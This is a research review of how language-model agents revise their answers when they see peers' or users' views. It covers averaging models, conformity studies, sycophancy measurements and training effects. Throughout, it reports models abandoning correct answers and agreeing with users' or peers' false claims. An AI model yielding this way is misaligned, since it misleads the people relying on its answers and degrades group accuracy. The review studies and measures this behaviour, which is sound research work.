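A built-in leaning can be an opinion about the topic or a tendency to agree with whatever is under discussion. Negating the statement separates the two, because answers based on an opinion about the topic should flip. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of agents discussed a statement, and their opinions usually moved towards a point that depended on the topic, mostly in the first round. When the researchers measured the opinions with a negated version of the statement, the agents again showed a pronounced tendency to answer positively. With the model DolphinMixtral, some groups ended on the positive side under either wording.

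Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found drift strong enough to overturn a majority. Their 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In one set-up, 70 agents started at "strongly disagree" and 30 at "strongly agree", and links joined only agents from opposite camps. Agents running Llama 3.2 3B moved mostly to "agree" and "mildly agree". This network favours the minority, because each camp has half of the total centrality whatever its size. Even so, equally susceptible agents that averaged opinions would settle at neutral, so averaging does not explain the result. Agents running Gemma 3 4B hardly moved until the prompt included the distribution of their neighbours' opinions.

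The size of the drift in this experiment is hard to interpret because the rules fixed the step size in advance. An agent that accepted an argument moved exactly one point toward the speaker on a seven-point scale, and one that rejected it moved one point away. The experiment also used only one statement, so it can't show whether Llama tends to agree in general or just favors the view that it is the same ship.

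*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) accounts for the tendency to agree by using a six-item questionnaire with three reversed items. It also compares agents that discuss with agents that don't. Agents drifted from their assigned stance by different amounts depending on the model, across six models tested under matched conditions.

### Answers outside the range

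In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested how models revise their confidence in true, false and unsettled claims after a single exchange with a peer. He wrote a chat history in which the model had already stated its confidence in a claim, added a peer's confidence, and read the model's revised confidence from the probabilities of its next words. The experiment combined seven starting confidence levels, seven peer confidence levels, four message wordings and 45 claims. Including controls without a peer, it produced 73,080 measurements across eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

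Averaging with non-negative weights cannot put a revised answer outside the range between the model's position and its peer's, or move it away from the peer. Yet 22% to 68% of revised answers, depending on the model, fell outside that range, and 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer when the two positions were at least 0.30 apart.

Much of this may have little to do with peers, because the prompt assigned the model its starting position. Suppose the prompt assigns a model 65% confidence in a false claim, a peer reports 95%, and the model answers 20%. This counts as moving away from the peer, with a weight of −1.5, but the model may just have returned to what it believed before. Dhayalkar also gives a stricter count, which includes only answers that left the range in the direction opposite to the model's drift without a peer. By that count, the share is 4% to 13% for seven of the models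 and 38% for the smallest. Averaging still fails too often to ignore, but much less often than the headline figures imply.

The direction of the drift suggests that some models return to their own knowledge over an exchange. Llama 3.1 8B raised the average confidence in true claims by 0.19 and lowered it in false ones by 0.09. Qwen2.5 0.5B raised it by 0.23 for true claims and 0.25 for false ones, so it seems to have been agreeing regardless of the content.

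In groups of 12 agents, these drifts added up. Changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. This is consistent with Yazici and colleagues' finding that the network determines the speed of agreement, because Dhayalkar measured the end point. He also reports that DeGroot averaging's error in predicting the next step was 1.3 to 4 times that of a table of each model's measured responses. The comparison is a little unfair to DeGroot averaging, because Dhayalkar fixed the weight on the peer at 0.5 instead of fitting it.

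In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found answers outside the range of the starting answers even when models started from their own opinions. Three copies of a model received a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for possible diseases. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour. In 77% of the runs with Llama 3.1 70B, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest of the three starting values. The figures for Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b were 23% and 27%.

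To explain this, they add a hidden "anchor" for each copy, a fixed set of probabilities that keeps pulling on its answers. It differs from the first answer in the Friedkin-Johnsen model because it never appears in the conversation and has to be inferred. They fitted all three equations to the changes from round to round, then used two runs on each disease to predict the changes in a third. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means that simply guessing the average change would do better:

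| | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, fitted runs | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, new run | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B, fitted runs | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B, new run | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b, fitted runs | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b, new run | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The equation with a hidden anchor fits all three models well on old data but improves predictions on new data only for Llama. DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen predict new runs poorly for every model. Pokharel and Dantu describe gpt-oss as essentially averaging, which seems overstated because the equation explains only 13% of the variation.

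The interpretation of the anchor as Llama's internal belief is also open to doubt. In one run, the three copies started with nearly the same probability for COVID, about 0.60, and ended at 0.93. Averaging alone would have left them near 0.60. Under Bayes' rule, however, agreement between independent sources raises confidence. Llama may have been treating agreement among its own copies as new evidence, which would be a mistake because copies of one model are far from independent. The fit can't distinguish this from a pull towards a prior belief. Llama's larger movements did not go with better diagnoses. Its groups were right in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models' groups.

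### Weights that change with the question

The best evidence for averaging comes from multiple-choice questions. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, had five copies of a model read one another's reasoning for five rounds and state a probability for each option. They used GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and in most set-ups they gave the copies different roles, fields of expertise or styles of writing. They fitted a form of the Friedkin-Johnsen update in which a model's weight on its peers' current answers is

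(1 − anchoring weight) × (1 − weight on its own current answer)

The average KL divergence between the fitted and actual probabilities was 0.047, where zero means the two distributions match. The mean squared error was about 0.002, so the fitted probability for each option was typically off by four percentage points.

The fit error of 0.047 is small, but Bause and colleagues fitted many weights to little data. They estimated new weights for every question, which means 25 free numbers for a group of five. On a three-option question, five rounds provide only 50 numbers for estimating them. The copies also usually agreed by the end, and rounds in which they all agree provide little information about the weights. The error appears to have been measured on the same conversations used to estimate the weights. The hidden-anchor results show that a fit of this kind can be much worse on new data,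 so 0.047 is better evidence that averaging can describe a conversation afterwards than that it can predict one.

The fitted weights varied widely from question to question. Bause and colleagues therefore compare an exchange to a mixture of experts, in which a router determines which component's answer counts most for each input. An exchange has no trained router, and the members' reactions to one another give some first answers more influence than others.

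They also derive when this beats an ensemble with fixed weights. Let ψⱼ be member j's fixed weight and πⱼ its influence weight on the current question. Let rⱼ be its expected squared error given everyone's first answers, and let D be the spread of the first answers around their weighted average. The exchange wins if

E[Σⱼ (ψⱼ − πⱼ)rⱼ] > E[D_ψ − D_π]

The left side is the gain from moving influence to members with smaller errors, and the right side is the loss from averaging less varied answers. For models A and B from the earlier examples, with error variances of 1 and 2, raising A's influence from a half to two thirds gains 0.17 and loses 0.08. Giving A all the influence gains 0.50 but loses 0.75, which is why near-copying did badly.

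Routing can help even when no member is better overall. Suppose A has an error variance of 1 and B one of 3 on half of the questions, and the reverse holds on the other half. The best fixed weights are equal and give an error variance of 1. An exchange that gives three quarters of the influence to the better member on each question lowers it to 0.75, while one that gives the same share to the worse member raises it to 1.75. The exchange therefore has to favour the better member on more than three quarters of the questions to beat equal weights.

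In the experiments, influence went mainly to members whose first answers were confident, meaning that they put most of their probability on one option. Confidence relative to the other members mattered as well as absolute confidence. A statistical model using such features of the first answers and the copies' instructions could predict whether a given member would become the most influential one with about 90% accuracy. Always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time, since only one of the five members is the most influential. Confident members were also more stubborn, and stubborn members had more influence, although the link between stubbornness and influence is largely built into the Friedkin-Johnsen equation. More competent members, those with a higher probability on the correct answer, also tended to gain influence, but less clearly. Confidence thus seems to serve as a stand-in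 for competence, and influence will go to the wrong member whenever a model is confidently wrong.

The accuracy results support the routing idea on only one of three benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult questions, groups that exchanged answers beat the best-fitting fixed ensemble in 11 of 12 combinations of model and instructions, by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. They did so in 5 of 12 combinations on a test of social bias and in 1 of 12 on common-sense questions. The gains on MMLU-Pro may not come from routing, because the fixed ensemble combined only first answers, while the copies in those groups had five more chances to reason. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, more than half of the gain in individual accuracy also appeared when models answered again alone.

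### Why the studies differ

The five studies that test averaging most directly differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Questions | Starting position | How opinions became numbers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | Contested topics | Assigned | Sentiment of messages | Set by the prompt |
| Probine and colleagues | Contested topics | Assigned | Similarity to reference texts | One set per model and topic |
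| Dhayalkar | True, false and unsettled claims | Assigned | Probabilities of the next words | Fixed at 0.5 for DeGroot |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Medical diagnoses | The model's own | Stated probabilities | One set per disease for new runs |
| Bause and colleagues | Multiple choice | The model's own | Stated probabilities | One set per question |

The starting position probably matters most. A model assigned a stance it doesn't hold can move back towards its own leaning, which looks like drift. When a model starts from its own answer, that answer already contains most of its leaning, so an equation that pulls it back towards its first answer can fit the data fairly well. This would explain why the fits are worst for assigned stances on contested topics. It doesn't explain Llama's behaviour in the diagnosis task, where it left the range after starting from its own answers.

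The number of free weights has the same effect. Yazici and colleagues fitted no weights, and their agents may have failed to follow the percentages in the prompt. Bause and colleagues fitted all the weights separately for each question. Fitting one set of weights per model and checking it on new multiple-choice questions would be more informative about susceptibility than either approach.

Another problem with scores based on text is that a model's wording can change while its answer stays the same. Qian tested this by secretly instructing one member of a two-model committee to oppose the other's conclusion. The share of replies in which the other member leaned towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but that member changed its chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. A sentiment score would probably show a large peer effect here, even though the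 peer had almost no effect on how often the member changed its answer.

Probabilities can also understate peer influence. Across a turn of debate, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to the option it already held rose from 92.1% to 95.5%, and for another model, Inkling, it rose from 96.3% to 96.9%. These models look almost immune to their peers because their probabilities were already near 100% and had little room to rise. Yet after a peer's objection, Qwen's most likely rating of its own earlier reasoning dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. As with Gemma in the previous section, much of the stability in Qwen's probabilities came from seeing an earlier answer. When the prompt began to include Qwen's own first answer, the probability of that option rose from 45.9% to 93.0%.

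### What a single number can still describe

A model doesn't have to be a pure averager for its susceptibility to be measurable. Suppose it revises as follows, where x is its own answer, p the average of its peers' answers and b its built-in leaning:

new answer = (1 − s − β)x + sp + βb

In the protocol from the previous section, the model's answers after seeing the two sets of peer answers then differ by s(p₁ − p₂), because the leaning cancels out. The protocol therefore measures the weight on peers even when the DeGroot equation describes the whole revision poorly. This assumes that the effect of the peers is roughly proportional to the distance between the two sets, which could be tested by adding a third set further away.

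The result is an average over a particular set of questions, asked in a particular way. One might report that on 100 estimation questions a model moved 30% of the way towards three peers whose answers appeared as plain numbers. The report should include how the peers' messages were worded, because wording can affect the result. In Dhayalkar's simulations, a population based on Qwen2.5 3B ended at an average confidence of 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged, with everything else the same.

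Such an average weight can predict how far a model will move, on average, in one round on similar questions. Predicting many rounds also requires the leaning, which gradually replaces the starting opinions. One also cannot tell from the average whether an exchange makes a group more accurate. In the routing example, A and B each have half of the influence on average whether the exchange always favours the better member or always favours the worse one, but the error variance is 0.75 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. To distinguish these cases, one has to estimate the weight separately for questions on which the model starts out more accurate than its peers and those on which it starts out less accurate.

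## Whether susceptibility is a stable trait of a model

A developer who measures a model's susceptibility on one set of questions usually wants to know how the model will behave on other questions and with other peers. Let yₘₜ be how often model m yields in situation t, where a situation is a combination of questions, wording and source of pressure. This rate has four parts:

yₘₜ = μ + aₘ + bₜ + cₘₜ

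Here μ is the overall average, aₘ is how much more model m yields than other models in general, bₜ is how much more all models yield in situation t, and cₘₜ is the effect specific to that model in that situation. Susceptibility is a trait to the extent that models differ more in aₘ than in cₘₜ. It can be a trait even if bₜ is large. If hard puzzles make every model yield 30 points more often, the models still rank in the same order, and in a group whose members all get equal attention, that order determines the direction in which an exchange shifts influence. So for susceptibility to count as a stable trait, the order should hold across tasks, wordings and sources of pressure, and over time.

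### Tasks and wording

The largest test across tasks concerns pressure from users. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (*Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, 2026) put 200 questions to eight models with reasoning switched off. Each model first answered alone. A scripted user then argued three times for a wrong answer, or for an opinion if the question had no right answer. The user either repeated the claim or added a fallacy or an emotional appeal. A model counted as yielding if its last reply endorsed the user's claim and its first reply had not.

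| Type of question | Conversations in which the model yielded |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues then fitted a regression with the task, the model, the kind of pressure and their interactions as predictors. Its McFadden R² was 0.523, where zero means the regression fits no better than the overall average. Removing the task and its interactions lowered the R² by 0.485, removing the model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the kind of pressure lowered it by 0.009.

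These figures don't rule out a trait, because the effect of the task could consist entirely of bₜ. But they imply that a regression with the model and the kind of pressure, and without the task, reaches only 0.523 − 0.485 = 0.038. A single yielding rate per model is therefore almost useless for predicting what will happen in a particular conversation. The model also contributes much more alongside the task (0.139) than without it (at most 0.038), which suggests that many of the differences between models are specific to certain tasks. (R² values of this kind don't add up exactly, so this is only a rough indication.)

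The individual rates also suggest that the models' ranking depends on the type of question. On personal choices, GPT-5.6 Luna yielded 91.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 44.2%. On the hard puzzles, Claude yielded slightly more often, 19.2% against 12.5%, though a gap that small could be due to chance. Some models ranked the same on more than one type of question. Gemini 3 Flash yielded most on both personal choices and unknown quantities, and Grok 4.3 yielded least on both personal choices and contested policies. The questions about facts can't be used to rank the models, since every model almost always kept its answer.

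Much of the yielding on hard puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Models gave in on 35.5% of the puzzles they usually got wrong when asked alone, and on 3.5% of those they usually got right. At maximum reasoning, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a wrong answer in any of the roughly 1,200 graded conversations about puzzles and equations, though some of the largest problems are missing from Claude's results because its replies ran past the length limit. On personal choices, maximum reasoning reduced how often Claude gave in to 25.2% but left Luna's rate at about 90%. So a susceptibility score describes a model at a particular reasoning setting, and changing the setting can alter the gap between two models.

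Agents under group pressure show a similar mix of stable and unstable results. In the simulated social situations of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), GPT-4o mini conformed least both overall (64%) and in the education scenarios (49%). Llama 3.3 70B conformed 92% of the time overall and 99% in education. In the social and workplace scenarios, however, every model conformed more than 84% of the time, which leaves little room for differences between models.

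Yang and colleagues varied the lead-in to the sentence that pushed the answer, but kept the sentence itself the same. The lead-in seemed to make little difference. Models yielded 15.0% of the time to plain repetition, 12.9% to fallacies and 13.2% to emotional appeals. These results don't show whether rewording the sentence itself would matter.

Larger changes in wording have larger effects. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions to which it knew the answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.) The prompt contained three arguments for the same wrong answer, written by other models:

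| | Persuasive arguments | Deliberately weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed perspectives | 35.75% | 10.25% |
| The same, plus a line stating that all three agree | 81.00% | 45.50% |

Llama could have inferred everything in the added line from the arguments, but including the line more than doubled how often Llama changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Naming the three models had no further effect.

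### Users and peers

Developers measure sycophancy towards users more often than conformity to peers, so it would be useful if sycophancy predicted conformity. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured both in 15 models, using multiple-choice questions on which either one authoritative user or three agreeing agents supported a wrong answer. The two rates correlated (R² = 0.31, p = 0.03). Zhang and Chen conclude that a "shared susceptibility factor" governs both.

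An R² of 0.31 leaves 69% of the variance in conformity unexplained, which is a lot for a factor that supposedly governs it. But the two rates could have more in common than this figure suggests. Their correlation is 0.56. If each rate is the sum of a shared factor and a part specific to that kind of pressure, and the specific parts are equally large in both rates, the shared factor accounts for 56% of the variance in each. The specific parts still make one rate a poor predictor of the other.

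With only 15 models, the estimate is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.83. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.56 means that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both measures about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be 52% and 81%.

The shared part may also reflect limited knowledge rather than a disposition to yield. Both rates come from the same pool of questions, and a model with less knowledge of them has more reason to defer to any source. Several of the models also belong to the same families, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so there are fewer than 15 independent cases.

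Zhang and Chen also examined the internal activations of three of the models. In each, user pressure and group pressure shifted the activations in directions less than 90 degrees apart, which they take as evidence of a common "compliance subspace". This is weak evidence, because any positive overlap between two directions puts them less than 90 degrees apart. In InternLM3 8B, user pressure acted mostly along one axis of their plot and group pressure mostly along the other. When Qwen2.5 7B was almost certain of its answer, a forceful group still had a better than 60% chance of changing it, and a single user had much less effect.

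Kumarappan and Mujoo compared pressure from a user with pressure from other models on the same questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave up its right answer 44% of the time when a user insisted on a wrong one, and 76% of the time when three named models argued for the wrong answer and the prompt noted that they agreed. When the prompt left out the names and the note about agreement, the model gave up its right answer 36% of the time. A low sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist its peers.

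### Who the peers are

Models are influenced more by some sources than by others, even when the answer is the same. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that up to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. They chose at random whether that answer was right. On reading-comprehension questions, models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts supported it and 16.0% when nine language models did. The four models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong on their own, so nine experts added about 25 percentage points to the error rate and nine language models added about five. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

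In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. Of the answers that changed, 81% to 95% (depending on the type of question) moved to the human's side when the human was an expert, but only 28% to 40% did when the human was a friend. Tests that use supposed experts therefore probably overstate how far a model yields to its peers.

This preference may be a guess about accuracy, since it disappears when the prompt gives the accuracy of each source. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine models received one clue of their own and the verdicts of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how often the clue and each adviser were right. A weight of 1 means that the models used a piece of evidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

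| Scenario | Accuracy of each clue and adviser | Weight on own clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Human and AI advisers received nearly the same weight in all three scenarios. Their weight relative to the model's own clue varied greatly, however, and the paper concludes that the drivers of conformity are "not a fixed trait". It attributes the variation to uncertainty, but each level of accuracy was tested in a different scenario, so the subject matter could also be responsible. The high weights in the legal scenario also have little practical effect, because evidence that is right 55% of the time barely changes the model's confidence at any of these weights. When a single adviser contradicts the clue, the model ends up about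 54% confident in the adviser's verdict.

The paper's regression can't show whether some models are consistently more susceptible than others, because it used the same weights for all nine models and let them differ only in a general preference for one of the two options. The paper still treats the pattern as universal because the regression found no variation between models.

Group labels affect conformity too. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 open models followed unlabelled peers to a wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the prompt put the peers in the model's own group and 7.6% when it put them in another group. The groups were AI or human, model families, or arbitrary labels ("blue" and "green"). For model families the rates were 16.4% and 6.9%, although the increase for the model's own family could be due to chance. If the prompt names the models, a test with copies of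 one model may therefore overstate how often that model would yield in a mixed ensemble. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate for unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects.

Describing the peers as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Such labels don't necessarily change how the models rank by conformity, because they often shift most models in the same direction. For example, ten of the 12 models conformed more to peers labelled as their own family than to unlabelled peers. The clearest exception is Llama 3.2 3B, which had by far the highest rate without labels, 40.8%, but conformed less under every group label, including its own group's.

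Studies disagree about whether one ally helps a model resist a majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference. When the model's own group formed the wrong majority, an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. But in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), one ally lowered conformity on moral questions in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen-3.7-Max. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that Llama 3.1 8B yielded in 5% of cases instead of 76% when one of the three peers argued for the right answer.

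The number of opponents probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Llama also resisted when only one of six peers dissented. A more likely reason is that Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions that Llama answered with high confidence, so a single reminder of the right answer may have been enough to keep it from switching. On harder questions, the model is less confident in its initial answer.

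### Where the tendency comes from

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to be an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many researchers attribute models' deference to this later training, since people tend to rate agreement highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If every answer to a user's false claim either agrees with it or does not, it follows that

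odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (mean of e^(βr) for agreeing answers) / (mean of e^(βr) for the others)

Suppose a base model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If the ratio of the two means is 1.5, the trained model agrees 27% of the time. If the ratio is 0.5, it agrees 11% of the time. Training therefore increases agreement only if the reward favours it, and it can't create agreement that the base model never shows. On some real prompts, agreement earned a higher measured reward than correction.

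Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and trained versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen under three kinds of peer pressure. The base version yielded at least as often as the trained one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest reported difference was for Qwen when the peers' arguments appeared in the prompt as the model's own earlier replies. In that case, the base version gave up 92.0% of its right answers and the trained version 37.9%. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the tendency to yield comes from learning to predict text and that later training partly corrects it.

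However, base and trained models may not be doing the same thing. The prompt ended just before the answer letter, so a base model given three arguments for A may print A because it is the likely next letter in such a text, rather than out of deference.

The two papers are compatible because they study different sources of pressure. People who reward agreement with themselves have no obvious reason to reward agreement with another model. The same training could make a model more sycophantic and less conformist, and different training methods would produce different combinations. This might partly explain why the two rates correlate only moderately across models, though nobody seems to have tested it.

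How often a model yields to peers can depend on how their arguments are presented, even when the same layers are involved. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the effect of peers on Llama 3.1 8B to layers 14 to 18 of its 32. When they replaced the model's internal state at layer 18 or later with its state from a run without peers, they restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. Layers 14 to 18 were involved whether the arguments appeared in a user's message or as the model's own earlier replies, but the number of wrong peers needed to make the model yield in most cases differed. With three of four peers wrong, Llama yielded 13% of the time when the arguments were in a user's message and 60% when they appeared as its own replies. With all four wrong, it yielded in most cases in both formats.

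Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along with others to fit in. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative conformity by having models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. They assigned each model a preference and told it that its peers preferred the other fruit. Four of six models conformed more when the ballot carried their names than when it was secret. Five conformed more when the vote would count in a performance review.

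GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the review, while Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time when the ballot was named. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the conditions. The term cₘₜ captures such differences, which can change how the models rank in susceptibility from one social setting to the next.

The result may not extend to questions with right answers. Agreeing with peers about which fruit to prefer has no downside, particularly when the preference came from the prompt. On factual questions, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that users' false claims had almost as much influence when the users would never see the answer as when they would.

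Bito and colleagues also compared the named ballot's effect on Llama 3.1 70B's activations with the effect of telling the model that its peers were well informed. The two shifted the activations in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. This is preliminary evidence from a single model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have the same internal response to all social pressure.

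### Current models and new versions

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's experiment for six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had each model fill the blank in ten sentences 100 times and noted which words it used. The model then chose between its favourite word and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the less popular word of the pair. Two further options, both far from the favourite word in meaning, served as fillers. With ten participants, the average shift towards the group's word was:

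- 49 percentage points if the model sometimes used that word itself
- 30 points if it never used the word but the meaning was nearly the same
- 24 points if the meaning was partly the same
- 0 points if the meaning was clearly different

Current models still follow a group when its answer is plausible and ignore it when the answer clearly doesn't fit. This agrees with the low conformity rates that Yang and colleagues reported for established facts. Much of this conformity therefore isn't an error, since a sentence can have several good completions.

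For words that the models sometimes used themselves, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash also shifted the most in every other type of comparison where models moved noticeably, as one would expect if susceptibility were a trait. But the comparison between models is rough. There were only two to eight questions per model about words it sometimes used, and the researchers built each model's options from its own answers, so the models chose between different words.

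A comparison of the same model in different experiments shows how poorly a single rate transfers:

| Model | Situation | Yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three named peers argue for a wrong answer (Kumarappan and Mujoo) | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One of the three argues for the right answer instead | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three named peers argue for a wrong answer (Kumarappan and Mujoo) | 5% |
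| Qwen2.5 7B | Three agents forcefully agree on a wrong answer (Zhang and Chen) | over 60%, even when nearly certain |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A user pushes a wrong fact (Yang and colleagues) | under 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A user pushes a wrong answer to a puzzle it can't solve (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A user contradicts its answer (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad) | 78% |

The last figure includes many cases in which Claude was wrong and the user was right, so not all of it reflects failure. Still, nobody could have predicted any of these rates from another rate for the same model. The evidence best fits a weak trait. A few models rank near the top or bottom in several tests, but for most pairs of models, knowing which is more susceptible in one situation doesn't reliably predict which will be in another. For an ensemble, it is safer to measure susceptibility with the question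 type, peers and reasoning setting that will be used.

Stability over time is the requirement with the least evidence, since none of these studies retests the same model months later. Later versions can certainly differ. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy has "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that result is about users and can't replace a test with peers. Models with similar names can also respond very differently to a group. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of agents running Qwen3.5-4B gave in to their peers, compared with 39% of those running Qwen3.6-27B. The cause is unclear because the two models differ in both size and version. Even so, a developer who replaces a model with its successor should measure susceptibility again.

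## Whether more accurate models yield less to wrong answers

An exchange between models is most likely to harm a group's accuracy when its accurate members are also easily swayed. More accurate models tend to give up fewer right answers, but the relationship is loose, and the more accurate of two models is quite often the easier one to sway.

### Accuracy and conformity in 23 models

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight (downloadable) models on three datasets. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GPQA has 427 very hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions without answer options. Each model answered first alone and then under 18 other conditions, in which the prompt listed what other AI assistants had supposedly said. The conditions with wrong peers used only questions the model had got right alone, and those with right peers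 used only questions it had got wrong.

The table shows how many right answers the models switched to the peers' wrong one:

| What the prompt reported | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong peers and one right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, all "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
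| Four wrong peers, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

On every dataset, at least 21 of the 23 models conformed more when more peers were wrong and less when the peers were more certain. The one-line reason ("It aligns with the standard interpretation") had no substance and made little difference.

The second prompt did not show the model its own first answer, which probably raised these rates. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma switched about twice as often when its first answer was hidden. The wrong option on the multiple-choice questions was arbitrary, so it was often less plausible than a real peer's mistake, which probably lowered the rates. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

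Against four wrong peers on MMLU, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7% of its right answers, while Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up only 1.8%. More accurate models tended to conform less, with a correlation between conformity and accuracy of −0.64 on MMLU, −0.49 on GPQA and only −0.17 on SimpleQA. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the more accurate model is also the more conformist one in about 28% of randomly chosen pairs on MMLU, 34% on GPQA and 45% on SimpleQA. These figures are rough because they are based on 23 models, and the 95% interval for MMLU is about 19% to 40%. The more accurate model should be the more conformist one less often in pairs with a large gap in accuracy.

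More accurate models tended to change their answers less, whether their peers were right or wrong, and this pattern usually makes an average more accurate. On MMLU, accuracy correlated at +0.67 with resistance to wrong answers and −0.42 with receptivity to corrections. The second correlation is weaker, and on GPQA it could be due to chance.

ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B may be an example of an accurate model that conforms a great deal. It gave up 58.5% of its right answers on MMLU and 96.0% on GPQA. Hussain and Nielbo don't single out such models, and their list of models gives conformity but not accuracy, so this is a guess based on the model being fairly large and from 2025.

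The models ranked in almost the same order of resistance on MMLU and GPQA, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This order was much more stable than in the previous section's comparisons, probably because the peers, wording and answer format were all the same. The ranking on SimpleQA, which has a different format, correlated at 0.74 with MMLU and 0.65 with GPQA. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the most resistant model on both multiple-choice sets, gave up 63.0% of its right answers on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that knowing many facts doesn't help a model check any particular one, which would also explain why accuracy and conformity are almost unrelated on SimpleQA.

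### Lucky guesses

A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the test counts these lucky guesses as right answers that the model should defend. Average accuracy on GPQA was 36.9%. If the models answered some questions reliably and guessed at random on the rest, they answered about 16% reliably and guessed another 21% correctly, so 57% of their right answers were lucky guesses. On MMLU the share is about 12%. There is no good reason to keep a guess that four peers contradict, so these cases inflate the conformity rate.

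To filter out some lucky guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at right answers that a model had kept after seeing one peer's wrong answer. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other right answers. The filter also removes answers that a model knew but gave up easily, so 14.7% probably understates how often models give up MMLU answers they know.

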